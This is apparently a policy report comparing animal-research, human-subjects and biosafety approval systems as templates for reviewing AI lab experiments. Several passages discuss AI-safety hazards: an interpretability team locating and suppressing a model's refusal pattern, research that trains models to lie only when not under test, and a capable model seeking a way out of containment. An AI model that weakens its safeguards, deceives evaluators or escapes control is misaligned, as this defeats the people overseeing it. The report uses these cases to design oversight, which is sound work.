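European Union law on animal research makes the program the normal unit of review. *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) requires each member country to authorize a project before it starts. It defines a project as "a programme of work having a defined scientific objective" and involving one or more procedures on animals. Officials from the member countries and the European Commission agreed on how to interpret several of the directive's articles in the National Competent Authorities' *Working document on specific articles in Directive 2010/63/EU* (2011).

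That definition covers a wide range of projects. The officials' smallest example is one scientist who takes blood once from a single species. The largest is a department's drug discovery program, with many scientists, species and complex procedures. Stanford would turn down a protocol for an entire department, but the European definition allows a project that large if the work has a defined objective.

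A government-designated authority first evaluates the project's scientific aim and asks whether the researchers could replace the animals, use fewer or cause less suffering. It classifies the severity of each procedure, then weighs the expected harm to the animals against the likely benefit. The authorization covers only the procedures the authority evaluated, at the severity it assigned, so researchers can't add others just because they fit a broad objective.

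An authorization lasts at most five years. The researchers need an amendment for any change that may harm the animals' welfare, and the authority can withdraw its permission if they depart from the terms. After a project that uses primates or involves severe procedures, the authority must also assess whether the project met its aims and how much harm the animals suffered. The four universities' umbrella rules include no comparable check of the forecast against the result.

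Authorities must normally decide within 40 working days of receiving a complete application, but they may extend this once by 15 working days. The European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024) counts around 15,000 authorized projects a year from 2018 to 2022 in the EU and Norway. The share of decisions that took more than 40 days fell from 33% to 25% over the period. Authorities refused between 3.5% and 6.7% of applications each year. These figures don't show how many experiments each decision covered, because a project may involve taking one blood sample or cover a department's work for five years.

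### When a method is enough

The directive also allows a still broader permission for what it calls multiple generic projects. A country may authorize several projects together if the same organization carries them out and they either satisfy regulatory requirements or use animals for production or diagnosis with established methods. The standard example is safety testing of new chemicals, where the law prescribes which tests a company must run on a given class of compound, and the animal studies vary little from one compound to the next.

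The National Competent Authorities say this is acceptable because the procedures are generally well established, and people understand the likely effects on the animals and can limit them. An evaluator is therefore unlikely to meet anything new or contentious. Their other examples are making antibodies for diagnostic kits and breeding defined lines of genetically modified animals.

Stanford takes the opposite position on methods. It says an umbrella protocol should not cover, for example, "all survey studies" or "all interview studies" on different topics. The university doesn't give its reasons, but one may be that a board can learn very little about a study's risks from its method alone. A survey about childhood abuse is much more likely to distress respondents than one about breakfast cereal.

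With a standard toxicity test, the procedure determines much more of the harm. An evaluator who knows the species, the dosing schedule and the point at which staff will end an animal's suffering can predict much of what the animal will go through, even without knowing the compound. Approval by method makes sense to the extent that the method predicts the harm. Stanford and the EU may both be applying this principle, but to methods that differ in how well they predict harm.

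The European permission limits the purpose of the work as well as the method, so it is narrower than "approval by method" suggests. A university biologist who used a familiar procedure for basic research would need an ordinary project authorization. The person in charge of a generic project must still be able to justify each study before using any animals, including the number of animals and the lack of an alternative. The authority approves the method in advance, but the researchers themselves judge whether a particular study is needed.

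A "well understood" procedure can also be severe. The directive has a separate simplified procedure that excludes severe procedures and primates, but the article on multiple generic projects has no such exclusion, so a country could in principle include a severe test with predictable effects. Anyone who borrows the idea for AI would have to decide whether predictability is enough or whether the possible harm must also be small.

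The European Commission counted 2,528 multiple generic projects in five years, about 3% of all authorizations, and roughly six in ten were for regulatory purposes. One generic authorization may replace many separate ones, so these projects could cover a much higher percentage of studies. Under the same directive, Slovakia put 42% of its projects in this category, while France, which decides thousands of applications a year, had none.

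### Two AI programs under these rules

The American and European rules were written for research on people and animals, but their tests for which studies belong under one approval can be tried on AI research. Interpretability research, which examines a model's internal activity to learn how it produces its answers, is a good first case. Suppose a team spends two years finding out how one language model represents dates and places. The team feeds the model text, records the numbers the model computes internally, and looks for patterns that correspond to a particular year or city. Sometimes it alters a pattern to see whether the model's answer changes.

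This program would easily pass a Stanford-style test. It has one team and one topic, and a reviewer could learn what the runs involve from sample texts and a range of model sizes. Recording a model's activity also comes close to the European idea of an established method with well-understood consequences. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the team does not need to give the model internet access or any other means of acting. The program would still not qualify under the European rule, which limits the purposes a project can have and excludes basic research. A lab adapting the rule might drop that limit for work this predictable.

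The alterations need more care than the recording. A team that can find the pattern for Paris may also be able to find the pattern that leads a model to refuse dangerous requests, and then suppress it. That experiment would use the same technique and might fit the same broad topic, "how models represent concepts," but the altered model would help with requests the original would refuse. A program approval could cover recording in general and alterations that concern dates and places, but exclude any alteration that weakens a safeguard.

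In the second program, researchers train models to deceive. They usually do this to find out whether their tests would catch a model that became deceptive by accident. A team might train small models to answer honestly when they appear to be under test and falsely at other times, then check whether detection methods can identify them.

This program is as unified as the first, with one team, one aim and a consistent design, so it would pass a Stanford-style test of what the studies share. Such a test shows whether a reviewer can understand the studies as a group, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous they are, so the universities add separate limits on risk or on who may take part. Iowa's minimal-risk rule might admit only the smallest models, with no tools and no outside users.

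The answer is clearer under the European test for generic projects. Fine-tuning is a well-established method, but its effects in this program aren't yet well understood. The team is running the experiments to find out whether a model trained to lie about one subject will lie about others, and whether further training removes the tendency or only hides it. The program therefore shouldn't get a generic approval, even if each training job looks routine.

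An ordinary European-style project authorization would suit it better. The reviewer could list the permitted procedures and rate the danger of each. Training a small model on a machine without a network connection might get a low rating, while letting a deceptive model write code that the company uses would get a high one and could stay outside the approval until the team asked to add it. The look-back would also be valuable, because the reviewer could compare the team's forecasts of how deception would spread with what the models actually did.

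Routine safety tests on new AI models look like the closest match to chemical testing, since the test stays the same and only the thing under test changes. But an unfamiliar chemical doesn't look for a way out of the laboratory, and a more capable model might, so familiarity with the procedure predicts less of the harm. (Biosafety rules face a related problem with connected programs of biological work.)

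### Ethics review as a condition of AI funding

Stanford has also tried reviewing whole AI projects for their effects on society, which the Common Rule excludes from IRB review. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year in *ESR*. Several of them designed or ran the process, and they brought in researchers from outside the review's faculty to conduct the evaluation interviews.

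Applicants attach a short statement to their grant proposal. The statement describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and the design choices that will reduce them. HAI first selects proposals on merit. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each selected proposal, rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases and may ask a team to respond. HAI doesn't release the money until the process is complete, though it keeps the final decision on funding.

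One project aimed to sense stress at work without physical contact or other intrusion. The researchers recognized that oppressive employers might use it for surveillance, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a discussion, the team wrote about protecting its data and agreed to explain the system's privacy features in every paper from the project. The panel then recommended funding. The promise may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from buying a version without those features.

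The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported all 41.

The evaluation surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed projects, and researchers from 23 projects replied. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

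Nonresponse adds to the doubt. If none of the 12 projects that did not respond had changed, the overall figure would fall to just under 40%. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new research question to an extra sentence about privacy. Bernstein and colleagues report that four of 16 interviewees could name concrete changes, and two of those four described significant ones. One engineering team was considering making privacy its leading research question. Six others expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Another said the review might have changed the project, but the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. That is only one case, but it supports reviewing plans before the work starts.

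Self-reports can't establish what would have happened without the review or whether it prevented harm. The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and some participants had applied to the program partly because it included the review. Participants may also have spoken well of the review because they had to complete it to receive their grants. Still, every respondent said they would submit another project to it, though some would do so only if the funder required it.

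The panel's written comments are better evidence that outsiders add something, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or gratitude. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panelists raised an ethical issue that the researchers' statement had not mentioned. That count may overstate what the teams had missed, since they had little space and could have left out risks they knew about. The evaluation also didn't test whether the issues were serious.

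Later figures mostly measure activity. By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, with more than $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was the most common risk, in 80% of HAI projects, and deliberate misuse came up in 61%. One team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found existing guidance inadequate, and asked the panel for help. The review's staff then developed a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine. This example is more persuasive than the survey result, but it was chosen by the people who run the review.

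No later study appears to have repeated the survey with a comparison group. The process is still in use. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a one-page statement and lists the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

Its leaders worry about growth. In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) say that reviewing hundreds or thousands of proposals takes a great deal of colleagues' time and could turn into an "ethics checklist." They add that there is no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects participants, so the IRB system isn't a proven standard to copy. The number of proposals may be manageable for a single AI company. The 41 proposals in the first year are almost exactly the workload of the hypothetical lab with 40 research programs.

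Such a lab would need to follow its programs more closely after approving them. Bernstein and colleagues contrast IRB protocols, which researchers must amend when the design changes, with their own plan to examine projects annually through grant reports. The 2026 seed grants last 12 months, so an annual check of those projects would come only once the work was finished.

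## Approving classes of work in biosafety

Biosafety rules mostly group work by how dangerous it is, whereas program approvals group studies by what the researchers want to find out. Under biosafety rules, two laboratories with unrelated aims may face the same requirements because they handle the same virus in the same way.

Biosafety rules sort work into a few classes by hazard and set the safeguards for each class, such as sealed cabinets, filtered air or protective clothing. Approval also becomes stricter as the hazard rises. Harmless work may need no decision, while the most dangerous work requires a government's permission. The classes save reviewers from working out precautions from scratch for every experiment, but the system relies heavily on putting each experiment in the right class.

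### Britain's four classes

Britain has used this approach for what its law calls the contained use of genetically modified organisms (GMOs), work done behind physical, chemical or biological barriers that protect people and the environment. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out the requirements in *What work with GMOs requires notification?*

| Class | Risk | First work of this class at the premises | Later work of this class |
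|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The notification for the premises covers it, and work starts once HSE acknowledges receipt | No notification |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory notifies HSE and starts 45 days after the acknowledgment, unless HSE objects | The laboratory notifies HSE and starts on acknowledgment |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate (3) or high (4) | The laboratory needs consent, which HSE grants or refuses within 90 days | The laboratory needs consent, which HSE grants or refuses within 45 days |

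Much of the work is class 1, so many experiments begin without HSE being notified of each one. The first class 2 project at a site falls between notification and consent, because the laboratory has to wait but can start if HSE doesn't reply. Presumably the wait gives HSE time to look into a laboratory it doesn't know, and it would learn much less from reviewing another project of the same class. In classes 3 and 4, even a laboratory with decades of experience needs HSE's consent for new work, though it gets an answer sooner than a new one would.

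The laboratory classifies its own work. It assesses the risks to determine which of four containment levels the work needs, and that level determines the class. A laboratory that underestimates a risk may put the work in class 1 and file nothing further, in which case HSE has no routine occasion to notice the mistake. China's AI measures have the same weakness.

Modified animals and plants fall outside the four classes. The laboratory must notify HSE only if the modification increases the risk to human health, and it can then start after 45 days unless HSE objects.

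### One notification for a connected programme

A laboratory can sometimes send one notification for several experiments in the higher classes. *The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014* (2014) allow the authority to accept a single notification for a "connected programme of work", defined as a series of contained-use activities that "form a coherent and integrated programme." The programme can extend over several premises.

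Suppose a team modifies a common cold virus to carry genes into lung cells, and plans to compare a dozen genes over three years. It could describe the virus, the kinds of genes and the experiments in one notification. A colleague's work on an unrelated soil bacterium would be unlikely to qualify for the same notification, even if it were done in the same building. But the definition doesn't say how closely the activities must be related, and the word "may" lets the authority ask for separate notifications. Stanford's umbrella protocols have clearer limits, because they require one lab and one topic.

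The notification must give HSE a general understanding of the types of organism involved, but the amount of detail can vary. Much of the detail concerns the construct, the piece of genetic material that researchers assemble and insert. Commonly used constructs need much less explanation than novel ones. The novel constructs that HSE says need a full description include those likely to change the organism's properties significantly, for example by letting it infect a new species, attack a different tissue or provoke a different immune response.

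If many laboratories have already put the same marker gene into the same harmless bacterium, approval of the class is based on their experience. When nobody has made the construct before, approval depends on a prediction, and the regulator needs enough information to check it. A standing approval can therefore cover both familiar and unfamiliar work, as long as the file contains more information about the less familiar work.

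Laboratories must also tell HSE about any significant change to work they have already notified. HSE explains "significant" in two slightly different ways on the same page. Under the first explanation, a change is significant if it increases the risks or introduces different ones, so that the reasoning behind the original risk assessment no longer holds. A change that forces people to alter their containment or precautions will "certainly" count. Under the second, a change must both alter the risks and lead people to change how they work.

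The difference between the two readings would matter a good deal for AI. Suppose a lab puts a much stronger model into the sealed environment it used for the old one and leaves every setting alone. On the first reading, the change is significant because the risk has gone up. On the second, the lab could argue that the change isn't significant because its working methods are the same. The first reading is safer to adopt, because the most worrying case is a lab that should have changed its precautions and didn't.

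A change of address or of the named supervisor is administrative and requires only an email. Moving the work to another site requires more, because the precautions depend partly on the building.

### How federal review moved to local committees

The United States began with more central control. NIH issued its first guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, when scientists had little experience of what the new organisms might do. From the late 1970s onward, NIH revised the guidelines to pass most routine decisions to each institution's biosafety committee (IBC).

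NIH's *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) lists the six categories of experiment that had grown out of this process. The most strictly reviewed category covered giving a microbe resistance to a drug, when the microbe was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make a disease harder to control. Such an experiment needed approval from the IBC and the NIH director, review by the federal Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), and 15 days of public comment. A less strict category needed approval from both NIH and the IBC, another needed only the IBC's approval, and one needed only a notice to the IBC when the work began. The least strict category was exempt.

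Human gene transfer trials had their own category. In these trials, researchers put genetic material into people, usually to treat a disease. No participant could enroll until the trial had completed registration with NIH, during which the RAC might select it for public discussion. The IBC and the IRB also had to approve the trial. Researchers then sent amendments, annual reports and serious adverse events to both NIH and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

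By the 2010s this looked excessive. In December 2013 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional protocols that met set criteria and would benefit significantly from the discussion. NIH narrowed the reviews, and very few protocols then qualified. In August 2018 NIH proposed to stop reviewing them. It argued that the FDA was already overseeing the trials, that a public database now listed them, and that gene transfer was treated differently from other clinical research. The change took effect in 2019.

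NIH's reasons for the reform were narrower than a claim that case-by-case review had been pointless. The reform removed one layer of review, while the FDA, the IRB and the IBC all continued to review gene-transfer trials. The finding that few protocols deserved a RAC review also came from NIH's own screening, and stricter or looser criteria would have produced a different number. If an AI lab abolished its internal review of risky experiments, there would usually be no regulator like the FDA still reviewing them.

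A class of experiments can keep its extra review after the reason for that review is gone. Gene transfer got extra review because the technique was new, and kept it after researchers, doctors and regulators had become used to the technique. The 2018 proposal dropped the RAC's part in reviewing drug-resistance experiments but left them under the NIH director. That class is defined by what the experiment might do to public health, which doesn't become less serious as researchers gain experience.

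### The 2026 draft policy

NIH's draft replacement for the Guidelines, published on August 19, 2026, combines approval of the institution with approval by class. An institution would first submit an assurance, as institutions already do for research on human subjects. The assurance would name the people responsible for biosafety and link to the institution's public procedures, committee minutes and incident reports. NIH would approve it for up to four years and could restrict or withdraw the approval. An institution without an approved assurance could not conduct research under the policy.

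The draft then sorts the work by who must approve it. One relevant scale, the risk group, describes the organism. Group 1 organisms are not associated with disease in healthy adults, while group 4 organisms are likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. The other scale, the biosafety level, describes the laboratory, from ordinary good practice at level 1 to maximum containment at level 4.

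| Who approves before work starts | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the full IBC | Novel or newly discovered agents with no risk group or recommended containment; a first request to lower containment for an agent in group 3 or 4 |
| The full IBC | Unmodified agents in group 3 or 4; toxins on the government's list of especially dangerous agents; lower containment for group 2 |
| One or more IBC members | Unmodified agents in group 2; modified agents in group 1; well-characterized cell lines; minor amendments |

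The bottom row is delegated review, the lightest form, which the current Guidelines do not allow. The members who decide can refer a case to the full committee. They must tell the committee about each approval when they grant it and report it in full at the next meeting. The report enters the minutes, which the institution must publish.

The bottom row may not be lighter for experiments that now need only a notice to the IBC, because the draft has no equivalent class. All work in its three tiers needs approval before it starts, even if one person can give it. Some low-risk work, including work with genetically modified plants, would no longer fall under the policy, but a researcher who now files a notice and carries on might have to wait for a delegate's approval.

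The draft's most original rule concerns containment. At present an IBC needs NIH's approval to lower the containment level for any project. Under the draft, NIH would decide the first request to lower containment for an agent in group 3 or 4, publish each approval, and leave later requests to the IBCs. For example, a laboratory might want to handle a weakened strain of a dangerous bacterium in an ordinary level 2 room. The first request would describe the strain, each type of experiment and the proposed containment, and include data showing that the strain has lost its ability to cause disease. Other institutions could then rely on the published decision, though each IBC would still have to approve the work and could require more protection.

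This works much like legal precedent, in that the laborious analysis happens once and local committees then apply it. It is hard to decide what counts as the same case. The draft refers to agents that NIH has "previously approved" for lower containment, but it doesn't specify how similar the later strain and experiments must be. A second laboratory might use the same strain but spray it into the air, which creates a risk the first laboratory never had. The IBC's risk assessment is supposed to catch this.

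### What biosafety professionals objected to

ABSA International (2026), the main professional association for biosafety staff, wrote to NIH in March 2026, five months before the draft appeared, in response to ideas that NIH had raised in public meetings. The association supported tiered oversight, delegated review and a wider scope, and it attached comments from surveys of people in the field. The comments are individual opinions, with a count of "likes" from other respondents, so they show what worried some practitioners but not how common each worry was.

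Several respondents complained about the present system. At one institution, researchers had to return to the full committee each time they inserted a different gene into a low-risk virus. Another respondent reported a committee chair's estimate that one reviewer or the biosafety officer could handle three-quarters of the committee's work. Delegated review would help in both cases.

Others feared that safety staff would lose leverage over researchers if federal oversight were reduced. One of the most popular comments, with ten likes, said that scientists already resist the basic precautions for low-risk work unless staff can point to the NIH Guidelines. This complicates the case for exemptions, because a rule that catches few dangerous experiments may still be the reason people wash their hands and label their waste. Five people liked a reply proposing that low-risk work should at least require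 registration and a basic review.

One respondent raised a more technical objection about weakened strains, arguing that a well-documented harmless strain of a group 3 organism is very different from the ordinary organism, and that the local IBC should be able to lower its containment without asking NIH. Under the draft, the first request to lower containment still goes to NIH, and weakened agents are among the examples given. NIH has a reasonable case, since someone must check the evidence that a strain is harmless, and one careful check could serve everybody. But the respondent is right that the risk group alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a modified organism is.

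The association's own proposal would give committees more freedom to decide which experiments need full review. Each committee would write into its charter which moderate-risk experiments qualify for delegated review, according to its members' expertise. Group 2 agents or procedures that an institution rarely reviews would go to the full committee. The same experiment could therefore qualify for delegated review at a large medical school but need full review at a small college. This matches review to each committee's expertise, but makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a committee has put an experiment in the wrong tier.

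Funding came up repeatedly. The association asked for standards and funding comparable to those of ethics boards and animal research committees. In NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), campus safety staff said that small institutions often struggle to staff an IBC and would have more trouble than large ones handling a broader scope. At a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology, some participants wanted biosafety officers to decide on certain experiments that would otherwise go to NIH, according to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026). Moving decisions to local staff would speed up review only at institutions that have the staff to make them.

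Some respondents questioned whether NIH should run the system. Because NIH is a funder, its rules apply to biomedical research at institutions that take its money, including privately funded research, but not to companies that take none. Nine people liked a comment saying agencies with legal powers should take over.

Nobody in this debate had good figures on how often the classes are wrong. One respondent wanted incident and inspection data collected nationally before any reduction in oversight, because the existing data are scattered and unpublished. The draft would partly meet this request by creating a center to analyze incidents and near misses. Institutions could report near misses voluntarily, and NIH would not use those reports against them unless there had been a laboratory-acquired infection or a release into the environment.

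Comments on the draft closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH does not appear to have issued a final policy as of early December. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes the draft as a future replacement for the Guidelines, which remain in force. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the new classes could not apply before mid-2027.

### What would sort AI experiments

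Biosafety committees in different countries broadly agree that Ebola virus belongs in risk group 4 and a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* in risk group 1. People argue about the details, and some of the association's respondents wanted risk groups to be only one input among several, but a committee can at least look up a starting point. Reviewers of AI research lack that starting point because no comparable list of AI models is widely accepted.

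In 2023, Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels and tied the safeguards for a model to its capabilities. These levels classify models rather than experiments, and the same model could summarize a newspaper article in one experiment and attack a network in the next.

At least five features of an experiment could go into its class:

| Feature | Why it affects the risk | What a reviewer can know before the run |
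|---|---|---|
| Capability | A stronger model can do more with the same access | Test results for an existing model, or a forecast for one that doesn't exist yet |
| Tools | Software that runs commands lets a model act on its own answers | The list of tools, though not how the model will combine them |
| Autonomy | A mistake can grow for longer when nobody is checking | The time limit and the points at which a person must agree |
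| Data | Training on working attacks may teach a dangerous skill | The sources and general content, but rarely every item |
| Outside access | Errors can reach other people's computers | The intended settings, which someone still has to test |

Tools and time limits are easy to record, but capability is probably the most important feature and the hardest to measure. Testers know a model can break into a practice machine once it has done so, but a failure tells them only that it failed with those instructions and tools, and someone else may soon get a better result. Anthropic and its partner got outside access wrong in the security tests that reached real companies, even though it seems like a simple yes-or-no question.

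The features are also awkward to combine. With three levels for each, there are 243 possible combinations, too many for separate rules. A lab could classify an experiment by its highest score on any one feature, but that would put a weak chatbot with a web browser in the same class as the lab's best hacking agent. It could instead add the scores, but then low scores on the other features might offset a very dangerous capability.

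Biosafety avoids some of this trouble by rating the organism and the laboratory on separate scales. The reviewer starts with the organism's risk group, then asks what people will do with the organism. The draft gives needles, sprays and large culture volumes as examples of what may change the risk. A group 3 agent usually needs a level 3 laboratory, but it can need a higher or lower level.

A reviewer of AI experiments could similarly start with the model's capability and then look at what the experiment lets it do. The flaw-finding lab's old model, working on published puzzles, would start in a low class and stay there. Its newest model would start in a high class. The reviewer might lower that by one class if the model ran on a sealed machine with no tools, and would raise it for an overnight session with working credentials for a real network. Two reviewers might disagree about the middle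 cases, but they would be disagreeing about particular features of the experiment, which is easier to resolve than a disagreement about whether it "seems dangerous."

The sorting also has to be accurate on a large scale. If the hypothetical lab with 100,000 runs a year puts 95,000 in its lowest class, and one in a thousand of those belongs in a higher class, 95 risky runs will go ahead without review. A lab could have someone else reclassify a random sample of the lowest class. But a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one error on average, so it would help to take more of the sample from runs with strong models or unusual settings.

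A list of named models would be easier to apply, but it would go out of date quickly because an afternoon of fine-tuning can give a familiar model an unfamiliar property. American policy on dangerous biology has been moving away from lists for a related reason. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes a White House policy of July 28 that replaced oversight built around certain pathogens with categories based on the possible consequences of the research. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026) argues that biology changes faster than regulatory categories, since a familiar organism can also acquire an unfamiliar property.

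Categories based on consequences have their own drawback, because somebody must predict the consequences. One of the association's respondents asked NIH to keep "it depends" language out of its policy, because people without biosafety experience could easily misread it. An AI lab might use bright lines where it can, such as any connection to the public internet, and use judgment for features that have no obvious line. The White House policy also prohibits some research outright, including what it calls dangerous gain-of-function work, so a class system can have a top class for which no approval is available.

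### Whether anyone can classify a model before training it

A provisional class is often possible for small changes to an existing model. Under the draft policy, a risk assessment starts with the risk of the parent organism and then considers how the genetic modification might change it. Similarly, someone who fine-tunes a small, well-tested model to write better poetry could start from that model's class and would seldom need to change it. Fine-tuning the same model on thousands of working computer attacks would be a reason to raise the class before training starts.

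The draft also requires reviewers of an organism with several parents to consider the highest risk group among all the sources, and to assume at first that each genetic sequence will function as it did in its original host. They must also allow for the possibility that the combination is more dangerous than any of its parts. A lab that merges the weights of two models could use the same rule and base its initial assessment on the more dangerous parent. If it trains a small model on a large model's answers, it should count the large model as a parent too, because some of the large model's skill may carry over.

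A claim that a model has become safer needs evidence, just as a claim that bacteria have been weakened does. A lab might try to use training to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a toxin, then ask for the work to be moved to a lower class. The reviewer should ask for more evidence than a few refusals, because a little more training can sometimes restore that knowledge.

A new flagship model is harder to classify before it is trained. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as they add data and computing power, but this is a poor guide to which particular skills will appear. They do at least know in advance how much computing power they will use. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. But computing power is a crude measure of danger, because fine-tuning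 a powerful model may take very little extra computing power, and better methods can produce the same skills from a smaller training run.

So a much larger model should often be classed as "unknown" before training. Biosafety rules don't let anyone assume that an agent belongs in group 1 just because it is missing from the lists for groups 2 to 4. A novel agent without a recommended containment level goes to NIH, and the IBC can't approve the work until NIH has decided. The draft's definition of "novel" mentions organisms designed with the help of AI.

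A lab following this rule would put each new flagship in a high class by default and move it down if tests justified it. The burden would be tolerable because a developer trains few models of that size, compared with possibly thousands of small runs. The class would also have to apply during training. Developers now train many models by having them use tools and work through long tasks, so a model may be able to act on computers before anyone has finished testing it. The lab could test checkpoints and raise or lower the class as training proceeds, as long as it decides beforehand which results would make it stop.

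A finished model's risk class may change even if its weights don't, because better software around it, or just better instructions, can bring out skills that the first tests missed. Biosafety has a partial parallel. Risk groups take account of immunity and available treatments, so a new vaccine can make a disease less threatening without any change to the organism. But new methods don't usually make an unchanged laboratory microbe more infectious.

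Britain's first-time rule for class 2 might suit AI better if it applied to the model instead of the building. A lab would give notice and wait before first using a new model for a type of work, such as hacking tests in a sealed environment. Later tests of the same kind with that model would need only a notice. A 45-day wait would be too long for a company that replaces its best model every few months, and a week of testing by people outside the team might be more useful than six weeks of reading the application. The lab would also have to give notice and wait again if it gave an old model substantially better tools.

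## Approving an institution through an assurance

Biosafety rules rely on the institution to classify each experiment correctly and to staff the committee that reviews it. A regulator may therefore want the institution to make a commitment, such as the assurance in NIH's draft policy, before any work begins. Research on people has long had a similar arrangement.

The assurance is a promise to follow the Common Rule in all the research the rule covers. By law, an institution must give one before it can receive money for such research from the US health department, HHS. The institution, rather than its IRB, makes the promise, and the department's oversight office, OHRP, approves it.

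An assurance applies to the institution as a whole, and the IRB still reviews each study. According to HHS, OHRP's approval of an assurance means only that the institution has submitted the documents that make up its commitment, not that OHRP has found the institution to be following the rules.

The budget suggests that little checking takes place at this stage. OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) Form Supporting Statement* lists 12,533 active assurances in February 2025. It estimates that the government will receive about 13,000 filings a year and spend $400,000 reviewing them, or about $31 each. That might pay for checking that a form is complete, but not for finding out how a medical school reviews its research.

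### From one project to a whole institution

Assurances used to vary in scope. A single-project assurance covered one grant or contract. A sample form, OHRP's *Assurance of Compliance with DHHS regulations for Protection of Human Research Subjects*, has spaces for the project's title, federal number and lead investigator, and includes a statement that the IRB has approved the project at a meeting. The investigator, the IRB's chair and an official of the institution signed it. The officials who approved such a form therefore learned something about the study, and often received its consent form too.

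Institutions with many grants could negotiate a multiple-project assurance, formerly called a "general assurance" according to Concordia University Irvine. One covered the Johns Hopkins medical school, its main hospital and five related institutions.

OHRP then began to replace both kinds with a single form, the Federalwide Assurance (FWA), which other federal agencies could also rely on. It stopped routinely accepting assurances for individual projects at the end of February 2001, according to *How to file an FWA using the new system* (2001). In 2005, HHS required all the institutions it funded to hold an FWA by the end of the year. The FWA saved small organizations a good deal of paperwork, since most had needed a separate assurance for every HHS grant involving human subjects.

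In return, federal officials gave up the chance to examine each project, which they had under a single-project assurance. This shouldn't have reduced anyone's protection, because IRBs still had to review every study, but it made the government more dependent on IRBs to do so.

### What an institution promises now

An institution that signs the current form, OHRP's *FWA Form to 2029*, agrees to comply with OHRP's terms whenever it takes part in covered research and to use only IRBs registered with OHRP. It also names an administrator as its contact. The signer must have legal authority to act for the institution, and OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance Instructions* suggest a president, chief executive, provost or dean. HHS wants someone senior enough to influence the institution's culture and to take legal or administrative action if necessary. OHRP recommends that the signer not sit on the IRB.

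The assurance lasts five years. The institution must update it within 90 days if its legal name, its administrator or its signatory changes. None of these changes concerns the research itself, so a university could double its number of clinical trials, or start testing new drugs on people for the first time, without having to update its assurance.

OHRP shortened the form in March 2026, mainly to match the 2018 revision of the Common Rule:

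| Subject | Before | Since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles | The institution adopted a statement of principles for all its human research | The form requires no statement |
| IRBs | The institution named one or more IRBs | It promises to use only registered IRBs |
| Research without federal support | A US institution could choose to place it under the assurance | The form no longer offers this choice |
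| Institutions outside the US | They chose from several national and international standards | They follow the Common Rule, unless an agency accepts equivalent procedures |

OHRP expects the new form to take 20 minutes instead of 30. HHS's FAQ page still describes parts of the old form, with a notice to that effect. The accompanying terms are shorter too. In the 2017 version, OHRP's *Federalwide Assurance (FWA) for the Protection of Human Subjects*, institutions specifically promised to have written review procedures and enough staff for the IRB. OHRP's *Terms of the Federalwide Assurance for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2025) leaves out both promises, but the Common Rule still imposes these duties on institutions that promise to follow it.

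The change to research without federal support has more practical effect. Previously, if an institution chose to include such research in its assurance, OHRP could investigate it. The institution can still apply the Common Rule to its privately funded studies as internal policy, but OHRP will no longer oversee them. AI developers' safety frameworks are also organization-wide commitments, but a government couldn't enforce them by threatening to withhold grants, because the companies don't receive any.

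### The death of a volunteer at Johns Hopkins

In the spring of 2001, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins's asthma and allergy center, volunteered for a study of how healthy lungs defend themselves against irritants. She inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical doctors had once used to treat high blood pressure. Her lungs failed, and she died on June 2.

The IRB at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had approved the study. After inspecting Hopkins in July, OHRP (2001) found that neither the board nor the investigators had obtained published reports linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The board had no animal data on inhaling the chemical, hadn't asked for any, and didn't know that the supplier had labeled it for laboratory use only. The consent form described hexamethonium as a "medication" and didn't mention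 possible lung damage.

The investigators had also changed the procedure without the board's approval. They dissolved the chemical in distilled water instead of saline, added sodium bicarbonate from the second volunteer onward, and later changed the equipment that turned the solution into a mist. They also failed to do the bacterial toxin testing that the approved protocol required for each solution. OHRP didn't attribute the death to any of these changes.

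The first volunteer to inhale hexamethonium had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The investigators didn't report this promptly, and they gave the chemical to more volunteers before the symptoms had cleared. Roche was the third person to receive it. Hopkins's own investigation concluded that the experiment most likely caused her death, and that the IRB shouldn't have approved the consent form.

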